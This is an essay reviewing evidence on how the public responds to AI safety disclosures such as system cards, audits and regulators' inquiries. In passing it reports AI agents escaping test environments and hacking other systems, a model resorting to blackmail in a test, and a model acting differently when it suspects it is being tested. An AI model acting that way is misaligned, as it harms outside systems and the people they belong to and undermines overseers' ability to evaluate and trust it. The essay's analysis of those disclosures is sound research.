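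The EU's AI Act relies even more on government readers. It requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the material they trained on. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but they do not have to publish their safety tests. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to send the office full safety reports, and to publish summaries where these would help reduce risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

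### Inquiries after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

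In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed the same two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency had begun its inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The disclosures may not have prompted the inquiry, since the agency's questions went well beyond the incidents.

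From the scrutiny point of view, disclosure worked as it should here, because officials learned of a failure and started asking questions, whether or not the public had read about it. But a company lawyer might conclude that an incident report gives investigators a place to start, while a competitor that kept quiet about a similar failure would face no questions.

But silence is risky too. The owners of a hacked system may discover the break-in, or employees may talk, and a company that has hidden an incident it had to report is in worse trouble than one that admitted it. The American agency's case would rest on unfair or deceptive conduct, so a false reassurance could put a company at greater legal risk than an admission. Companies may therefore keep disclosing but let lawyers choose the words, which would make the reports harder to understand.

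Nobody has measured whether the inquiries have had a chilling effect. Anthropic's November card, published after the subpoenas became public, still included the unflattering result that suspicion of being tested affected its new model's behaviour more often than the previous model's. That is only one card from one company, though.

American aviation regulators reduce the conflict by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar arrangement for AI incidents might encourage companies to report more of them. The public would then depend on officials to publish what they learned.

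## Whether the finding holds for AI

Officials can act on a disclosure regardless of how the public responds. The other three views are about the public's response, and their evidence comes almost entirely from nuclear reactors, genetically modified food, phones and vaccines. AI differs from these in ways that may make it easier to inform people but harder to reassure them.

### How AI differs from the older cases

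Most European shoppers already disliked genetically modified food when Scholderer and Frewer gave them information about it, and reading it reminded them of their dislike. Opinion on AI is less settled. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of British and American attitudes, the public may be more concerned than optimistic, but the balance varies between surveys and many people report both feelings. The share of young adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also rose sharply within a year. People with mixed feelings have less of a fixed position to defend, so new information should change their opinions more.

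Opinion on AI does not split strongly by party, so there is little reason yet to expect the polarisation that Kahan found on climate change, though it could still develop. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a test of campaign messages, found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Yet respondents supported all six AI policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

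People also use AI themselves, unlike nuclear reactors. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year. Regular use can show people how often a chatbot gets things wrong, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon. Users also have something to lose by refusing AI, unlike the shoppers who turned down genetically modified food. Mobile phones are the closest parallel among the older cases, because people carried them while worrying about the radiation.

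The biggest difference is that experts do not agree AI is safe. A health authority can say that most scientists see no convincing evidence of harm from phone radiation below the legal limits, but no AI company can say the same about catastrophe caused by AI. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

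Some of the people who build AI are among the most worried about it. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, the Center for AI Safety reported in its September newsletter. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, which is compatible with his estimate because the estimate concerns future models. But a reader who sees both judgments may wonder how much reassurance to take from a "low" risk rating in a system card.

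Experts may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments might not make them worry more, since people can understand an argument and still reject it.

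This disagreement changes what it would mean for information to "work". Researchers could usually treat a calmer public as better informed about phone masts, but they cannot do the same for AI because many accurate disclosures report a hazard. Companies also have no consensus on catastrophe to report, though they may have one on narrower subjects. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for socially beneficial AI.

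### Warnings of catastrophe

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints 50% and 70%).

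The 20-point jump in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People had only a few ranges to choose from, so the median could only stay the same or jump. Of the 89 people, 61% chose the same range both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers' estimates changed most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The newcomers may have had more to learn or felt more pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey had no control group to help separate these explanations, and one of the people running it had given the talk. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their median estimate before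 the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test on a less committed audience. The research group surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

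Even some of that movement was probably noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

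In the first, much smaller poll, the arguments came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose slightly. A system card looks more like the first poll, because it describes a danger and then the safeguards against it. But the first poll had only 40 people, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments.

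The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, possibly because it gave many participants a sensible reason not to raise theirs. According to a comment on the post, it gave 5% as an example of the risk experts saw. The median participant had started at 11%, so many already thought the risk was higher than that. A system card could also reassure readers if they expected something worse than what it reports.

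Longer reading seems to have more effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans packets of articles about AI and questioned them before and after reading. Four of the five packets were neutral, and whether they described AI in human terms made little difference. The fifth, which 97 people read, contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons.

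Readers of the alarming packet came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data fit a change that many times better than no change. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not how far they changed. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which one might expect such a packet to affect most.

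The result on safety testing matters most for system cards, because readers who doubt that tests work will not be much reassured by a good test result. It is also the weaker of the two results. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and the second set may have invited more doubt. Although Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, they judged the effect of the alarming one only by comparing its readers' answers before and after reading.

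Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings about existential risk make people forget the harms AI does now. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about present harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings.

Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people whether a text affected them than when they compare people's estimates from before and after reading. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 79% of respondents said that an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risk had made them more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, which asked for estimates before and after, only 20% of people raised theirs. The materials differed, but people who have just read a warning may also say it affected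 them out of politeness or because they agree with it.

### Warnings about everyday use

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues released the results of the most careful trial of risk messages about chatbots. They preregistered it and randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations about health.

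People who had seen the cards trusted chatbots less for health information (2.73 out of 5 versus 3.13, d = −0.45). Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26). The cards also reduced people's preference for a chatbot over an ordinary web search for medical questions, but did not clearly change chatbots' appeal as companions.

The cards did not, on average, make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had also hoped for that effect. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. This difference could be due to chance, and the margin of error is consistent with an improvement of at most about d = 0.07. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less lost more trust without a matching change in confidence.

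It is therefore uncertain whether the cards improved calibration. Without the cards, people who understood chatbots least trusted them most, so the drop in trust was probably in the right direction for that group. But the trial did not test whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, and it measured trust immediately after the warnings.

Warnings during real conversations had a different effect. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day and gave them a browser extension that checked every reply for problems such as invented facts or flattery. The extension hid its findings for the first week and showed them in the second. Average trust in chatbots hardly changed, slipping from 3.27 to 3.20 out of 5. Ratings of how often chatbots were correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87, and 44 of the 45 participants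 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms.

People's attitudes can change even when their trust scores do not. Of the 32 people whose score stayed the same, 19 later said they had become more cautious or critical. Some people trusted replies more when the tool did not flag them, which would offset lost trust elsewhere. Participants' behavior changed less than their stated attitudes. They asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of problem replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no control group, so some changes may also reflect what people were using chatbots for that week.

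These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who warned people about health answers and then asked about trust in health answers. Elangovan and colleagues asked about AI chatbots in general, and a person can doubt an invented quotation without thinking worse of the whole technology. Warnings may also help with a specific task. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave participants some protection when they received it before talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds.

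Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing calibration directly in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They introduced 418 people in Britain to an AI system that judges whether a mole looks cancerous. Some heard very little about how it performed, others saw examples, and one group also learned that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the system's answer. Everyone then rated its predictions in 15 cases.

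Knowing about this weakness affected how people rated individual predictions and how closely those ratings matched the system's real performance, though not on every measure. It did not reliably change their overall trust in the system. Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introduction explained about 3%. But part of the 31% results from how the match was calculated, because each set of cases also supplied some of the benchmarks for judging it. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were nearly equal, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

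*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a high-school student's exploratory survey of 52 people, found that some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. That may well happen, but the survey's ratings add little evidence for it. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version.

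### When a company or a government explains itself

The evidence so far concerns warnings about AI. In *The responsibility to inform*, an experiment led from the University of Melbourne, Xu and Dong (2026) tested openness by a company. They wrote two versions of a blog post from an invented firm, BrightPathAI. The open version described the firm's training data and known limitations, linked to user forums, and named an independent ethics board and a way to appeal. The other made vague promises about responsible innovation. They randomly assigned 270 people in the United States and 275 in China to read one of the two versions.

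The outcome was readiness to use the firm's product, on a seven-point scale that covered understanding it, feeling able to use it and wanting to learn more. Xu and Dong split the effect statistically into a part that passed through readers' impressions of the firm, such as whether it gave substantial information and accepted responsibility, and a part that did not. For the Americans these were +0.97 and −0.31, which implies a total of

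0.97 − 0.31 = 0.66 points

The total was about 1.42 for the Chinese participants. The negative part may mean that hearing about limitations put some Americans off, even though the firm's openness improved their opinion of it. This is a guess, because the split depends on assumptions the experiment could not test.

This is encouraging for companies, but it is not evidence that safety results reassure people. Xu and Dong did not measure perceived risk, and they changed several things at once, so the ethics board may have had more effect than the list of limitations. BrightPathAI also had no history, whereas readers of a real system card already have an opinion of the company. The study doesn't show how much that opinion matters.

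In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report a preregistered experiment in Britain on the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. When they described the AI as efficient, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When they emphasized risks, such as decisions that nobody could understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. Even good news about AI's performance can therefore make people feel less in control, and Slovic counted lack of control as part of dread.

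### Whether bad news moves people more

| Outcome | Message | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Talk and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | Up |
| Estimated chance of catastrophe | One short argument (AI Impacts) | Slightly up; down with counterarguments |
| View of AI's effect on society | Alarming articles (Hou and colleagues) | Less favourable |
| Trust in chatbots for health | Risk cards (Zhou and colleagues) | Down |
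| Overall trust in the AI | Live warnings (Elangovan and colleagues) | No clear change |
| Overall trust in the AI | Known weakness (Ventura and colleagues) | No clear change |
| Trust in government | Efficiency of AI (Wuttke and colleagues) | Up |
| Trust in government | Risks of AI (Wuttke and colleagues) | Sharply down |
| Readiness to use a product | Open company post (Xu and Dong) | Up |

Researchers have tested far more bad news than good, which is the main reason bad news looks more powerful in this table. None of these experiments gave people a reassuring safety result about AI and then measured how risky they thought AI was. Wuttke and colleagues compared a favourable account with unfavourable ones, but the favourable one was about efficiency, not safety. The most alarming messages were also among the longest, with several pages of articles or an hour in a lecture hall. The first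 AI Impacts poll and the Harvard event both presented reassuring and alarming points together, and estimates of the risk mostly fell in the poll but mostly rose at the event. It is plausible that worrying messages about AI move people more than reassuring ones, but nobody has tested this fairly.

The results are slightly more consistent with the view that information changes minds than with the view that it changes nothing. People's opinions of AI change when they read about it, and their trust in a particular use seems to change more readily than their trust in AI as a whole. But nearly all of these researchers questioned people right after the message, before the effect had time to fade.

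### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have shown members of the public real results from a system card and then measured how risky they think AI is. The nearest is probably *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which compared a short card about an AI system with a longer report. Its participants included 105 lay people, but the systems, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, were hypothetical. The study measured how well people carried out tasks with the card, not how worried it made them.

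A better trial would give each person one short text about a real result. Researchers would vary whether the result is reassuring or alarming, its source, and its format, with two versions of each, making eight texts. A ninth group would read about something unrelated. The reassuring result could be the rate of under 2% for complying with clearly harmful requests in the Claude Opus 4 system card, and the alarming one could be the 84% rate in the same card's blackmail test. The format could be the passage as published or a plain summary.

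The source is harder to vary honestly, because researchers can't credit an independent evaluator with a result that only the company has reported. They need a result that both have published. Reuel and colleagues found that two parties seldom report results for the same model and test, so researchers may have few results to choose from, and the two Opus findings may not qualify.

Before reading, participants would say how worried they were about AI and guess the result. A result of 2% will reassure someone who expected the model to comply with 20% of harmful requests, but not someone who expected it to comply with none. The guesses would also let researchers compare good and bad news that were equally surprising, which no existing study does. Afterwards, participants would rate the risk, their trust in the company and their willingness to use its products. They would also recall the result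 and say what it meant, so that researchers could spot misunderstandings. A month later, they would answer the same questions.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people they need in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Zhou and colleagues planned for about 90 people per group, because they were looking for an effect of 0.5. A comparison of two groups that size would miss an effect of 0.1 about nine times in ten.

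Each of the eight texts needs only about 390 readers, not 1,570, because all three comparisons use the same 3,140 readers. Half of them see the reassuring verdict and half the worrying one, and source and format are split the same way. Another 1,570 people in the unrelated group bring the total to about 4,700. Testing whether one choice changes the effect of another, such as whether an independent source helps good news more than bad, would take about four times as many readers if that difference were also 0.1.

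The follow-up needs a larger sample. If half of the effect has faded after a month, d is 0.05 and each group needs about 6,280 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. The questions about worry beforehand would reduce that number. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer removes about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49), so the trial needs only about half as many people.

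All of this is feasible. Zhou and colleagues paid participants $6 each, and at that rate the first session with 4,700 people would cost about $28,000 before fees. Anthropic's survey on trust in AI companies reached eleven times as many people.

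## Who publishes the information, and whether people trust them

Someone who reads that Claude complied with under 2% of clearly harmful requests usually also learns that Anthropic ran the test. A cautious reader will wonder whether Anthropic would have published a worse number. How much that reader's mind changes may depend more on this suspicion than on the result.

### How few people trust the companies

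In Anthropic's survey from late 2025, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot, and 45% had none. The questions in the two polls were different, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that trust rose. Also in September, nearly three in four people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

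Many AI experts share the public's distrust of AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the public, and nearly as many AI experts (55%), had little confidence or none that companies would act responsibly when building and using AI. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack this confidence. University experts have less to gain from thinking well of the companies, though they also see less of their internal work.

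None of these pollsters asked whether people would believe a test result. The closest question is in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which reports a June survey of 1,690 adults. At the time, Anthropic and the US government were arguing over whether a new model was safe. 30% trusted the government more to judge the model, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and the other 56% did not know enough about the dispute to say. If people have no opinion of a source, its name on a report may matter less to them than the polls on trust suggest.

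The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others trusted sources such as university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

### Wanting test results and believing them

In the Verasight survey, 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Support was nearly the same in both parties. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported publishing test results.

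Wanting disclosure is different from being reassured by it, so these figures don't show that system cards will win a company people's confidence. A tenant may demand to see the boiler's safety certificate because they suspect the landlord of skipping the inspection. Many of Verasight's respondents were suspicious of AI companies too. 43% thought the regulations these companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

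People also agree more easily with a proposal when the pollster mentions no drawback or alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. That is a large majority, but well short of 89%. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower AI development, and 86% still supported making companies meet independent safety standards. Americans want outside checks on AI companies, but these polls don't measure how worried they would be after reading the results of those checks.

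### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Few people can assess a reactor design or a virology score, so they may instead judge whether the people in charge seem competent and honest. In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported evidence for this from 90 students who rated 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities was correlated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit, but only for hazards the students felt they knew little about. If the same were true of AI, the publisher's reputation would matter a great deal, because hardly anyone feels able to assess a system card.

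The finding has not held up well. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with a preregistered analysis, covering 33 hazards and 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. When people's confidence in the authorities on a hazard was one standard deviation higher, they rated that hazard 0.16 standard deviations less risky. The figure was 0.15 among people who felt they knew less than average and 0.18 among those who felt they knew more, so trust mattered very slightly more where people felt better informed. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that the internet has since made people less dependent on officials.

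Pauer and colleagues found, in an analysis they had not planned in detail, that trust mattered a little more to people who felt they had too little control over a hazard. That might apply to AI, since nobody outside a company can stop it from releasing a model. But AI was not among the 33 hazards, and the trust question was about the authorities who regulate each hazard, while a system card comes from the company that makes the product. In earlier research on COVID-19, meat and climate change, Pauer and two colleagues had found that trust in authorities mattered more to people who felt they lacked control, but they did not find this for trust in industry.

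Trust may also be hard to rebuild. Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident at a reactor can fill the news for months, but journalists have nothing to report when a reactor runs safely for ten years. Slovic also saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of a very open democracy, in which social and technological changes steadily destroy trust.

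### Whether trust comes first

Trust may result from how people feel about a technology. Someone who dislikes genetically modified food may distrust officials for approving it. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this idea with British survey data in *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005). They concluded that trust in the regulators was better understood as part of people's general attitude to modified food than as the cause of that attitude.

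Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people studied. He also found that most of the research relies on surveys, which provide little evidence about cause. He called for experiments to test whether trust shapes attitudes to a technology or follows from them.

Research on AI has mostly not answered that call. Tampere University's *Relatedness and positive attitudes drive trust in AI and its developers* (2026) describes an international survey, and the word "drive" in the title is stronger than a survey can justify. Liking AI may lead people to trust the companies that make it, or the reverse. In an experiment with 508 people, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data made no significant difference to how trustworthy people considered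 it as a source on nanoparticles in sunscreen. People's existing attitudes mattered most. This fits the view that attitudes come before trust, although the researchers could not assign those attitudes at random.

Trust and worry can also coexist. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, describes a "vigilant trust" in which people trust AI and remain aware of its risks. A company might therefore earn more trust without making the public less worried.

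The dispute matters to a company deciding whether to bring in outside testers. If trust shapes perceived risk, a reassuring report from a trusted body should calm people more than the same report from the company. But if attitudes shape trust, worried readers may stop trusting the outside body once it reports that a model is safe.

### How much a good report should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reader's opinion of the source should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model is unsafe. They expect the company to publish a good report 95% of the time if the model is safe. If it is unsafe, they still expect a good report 80% of the time, because the company may miss the problem or play it down. After a good report, the probability that the model is unsafe is

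(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.32 / 0.89 ≈ 0.36

If 40 of 100 such models are unsafe, the company might publish good reports on 32 of those and on 57 of the 60 safe ones. Then 32 of the 89 good reports, or 36%, would describe unsafe models. A reader who reasons correctly would therefore lower their estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe only from 40% to 36% after seeing a good report.

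Now suppose the good report comes from an independent body that would pass an unsafe model only 20% of the time, and a safe one 95% of the time as before:

(0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.65 ≈ 0.12

A bad report from the company has a much larger effect than a good one. The reader expects one 20% of the time if the model is unsafe and 5% of the time if it is safe, so the probability rises to

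(0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.11 ≈ 0.73

| Source of the report | Chance the model is unsafe after a good report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 36% | 73% |
| Independent body | 12% | 91% |

A reader can be right to give little weight to the reassuring results in a system card while taking the alarming ones seriously, though this may look biased. They expect good news from the company whatever the truth is, so they learn little from it, but they can think of few reasons for a company to invent bad news about its own product. Slovic's claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain may partly reflect this kind of reasoning.

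About nine good company reports would reassure this reader as much as one good report from the independent body, but only if each company report were separate evidence. In practice, the same commercial interest could affect all nine.

The company also cannot expect its reports to lower this reader's worry on average. Before publication, the reader expects a good report with probability 0.89 and a bad one with probability 0.11. The average of the two possible results is

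0.89 × 0.36 + 0.11 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40

which is where the reader started. The same is true of the independent body. Its good reports are more reassuring, but the reader also expects more bad ones from it. Readers who reason this way become calmer on average only if the news turns out better than they expected.

Bayes' rule also explains how trust can follow from attitudes without anyone being unreasonable. Suppose two readers each think a company is equally likely to be strict, passing 20% of unsafe models, or lax, passing 80%. Either kind of company would pass 95% of safe models. One reader is 90% sure that the new model is unsafe, while the other thinks the chance is only 10%. When the company reports that the model passed, the worried reader's probability that the company is lax rises from 50% to about 75%, so they trust it much less. The relaxed reader's probability rises to only about 52%,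 so their trust barely changes.

These numbers are invented, and few people calculate this way. The reader may also trust the company too little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results that embarrassed them, which is a reason to think they would hide a serious problem less than 80% of the time. If the true figure were 30%, a good report should lower the reader's estimate from 40% to 17%, and a reader who stopped at 36% would be too worried.

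### Experiments on the source

To measure the effect of the source, researchers have to show people the same information under different names. The vaccine experiments on candour instead varied how open the message was. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the source. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post from the social network Weibo about a risk of AI, attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI before and after reading.

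This is close to the experiment Siegrist asked for, but the June 2026 release contains only the raw data and a description of the design, without results, so it does not yet show whom people believed. The design also has limits that analysis cannot remove. Every post was about a danger, so the experiment cannot show whether people discount good news from a company. Each source had only about 106 readers, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about d = 0.4 or more. Chinese readers may also see their government and companies quite differently from how American readers see theirs.

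If the Bayes example is roughly right, a warning from an AI company should be more credible than its reassurance, and perhaps more credible than the same warning from a journalist who needs a story. Coverage of the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test is consistent with this, because journalists treated Anthropic's account as reliable. But that is one case, and some readers may see a company's warning as a boast about its product's power.

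Much of the writing on audited and self-reported claims relies on analogy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable models, because many details are confidential for good reason, the rest take an expert to interpret, and outsiders are right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". They point out that investors rely on auditors who see a company's private accounts and publish a conclusion. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and stand to gain from more auditing. That does not make the argument wrong, but they tell readers to look for the same kind of interest in AI companies.

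Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain the problem. If used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, so honest sellers get no reward for quality. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safety has trouble proving that it differs from one that only claims to. A system card does not solve this, because nobody has verified it.

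Professional investors seem to have this difficulty too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper proposes independent certification, which its publisher, the Digital Trust Council, may have an interest in promoting.

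Auditing might make honest companies easier to recognise without making the public calmer. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people judge an AI model to be less risky when the same safety result comes from an auditor rather than from the company itself.

### Acts that cost the company something

A company can try to earn trust by doing something that a careless rival would find too expensive to copy, which economists call a costly signal. For example, delaying a profitable model for three months costs money, so it is better evidence that the company takes a risk seriously than a reassuring paragraph, which any company can publish.

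Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 American adults. In it, 72% favoured pausing or slowing AI development so that each model could be evaluated more carefully. 51% of respondents said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, and 55% said it would increase their trust in AI models. Most of these people said their trust would rise "a little". Among daily AI users, 72% said they would trust the models more.

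Even among opponents of a pause, 31% said it would make them trust the companies more. Of the people who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said they would still distrust AI, and 23% said they already trusted it. A sacrifice such as a pause seems likely to raise trust most among people who have not made up their minds.

The poll is weak evidence of what would happen in a real pause. The respondents were not a random sample of Americans, and they were predicting their own reactions. In studies of warnings about catastrophic risk, far more people said that a message had affected them than changed their estimates. Just Capital also did not ask whether a published test result would increase trust, so nobody can compare its effect with that of a pause. If every company paused because the law required it, nobody could tell from the pause which companies were careful. A company whose model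 was not ready anyway could also announce a delay and lose very little.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, the two largest American AI start-ups gave outsiders much closer access to their work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

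The comparison with bank examiners is only partly apt. Examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR is a non-profit that is there at Anthropic's invitation, which could end.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay a report. Limits on scope may matter more than redactions, because readers can see a blacked-out passage but may not notice that a question was outside the agreed scope. A delayed report may also come out after headlines about a new model have shaped opinion.

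These limits reduce how much a good report should reassure people. Suppose redactions, delays and a narrow scope raise the chance that an unsafe model gets a good report from 20% to 40%. The reader who initially saw a 40% chance that the model was unsafe would then lower that estimate to about 22%, compared with 12% if the report came from a fully independent body. That is still a much larger change than the company's own report could produce.

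Full independence would not by itself make an evaluator reliable. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. When the paper came out in January 2026, the best existing practice was at the lowest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. The autumn agreements may have raised the standard somewhat, because they give evaluators more private information. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so readers would need to know when a finding no longer applies.

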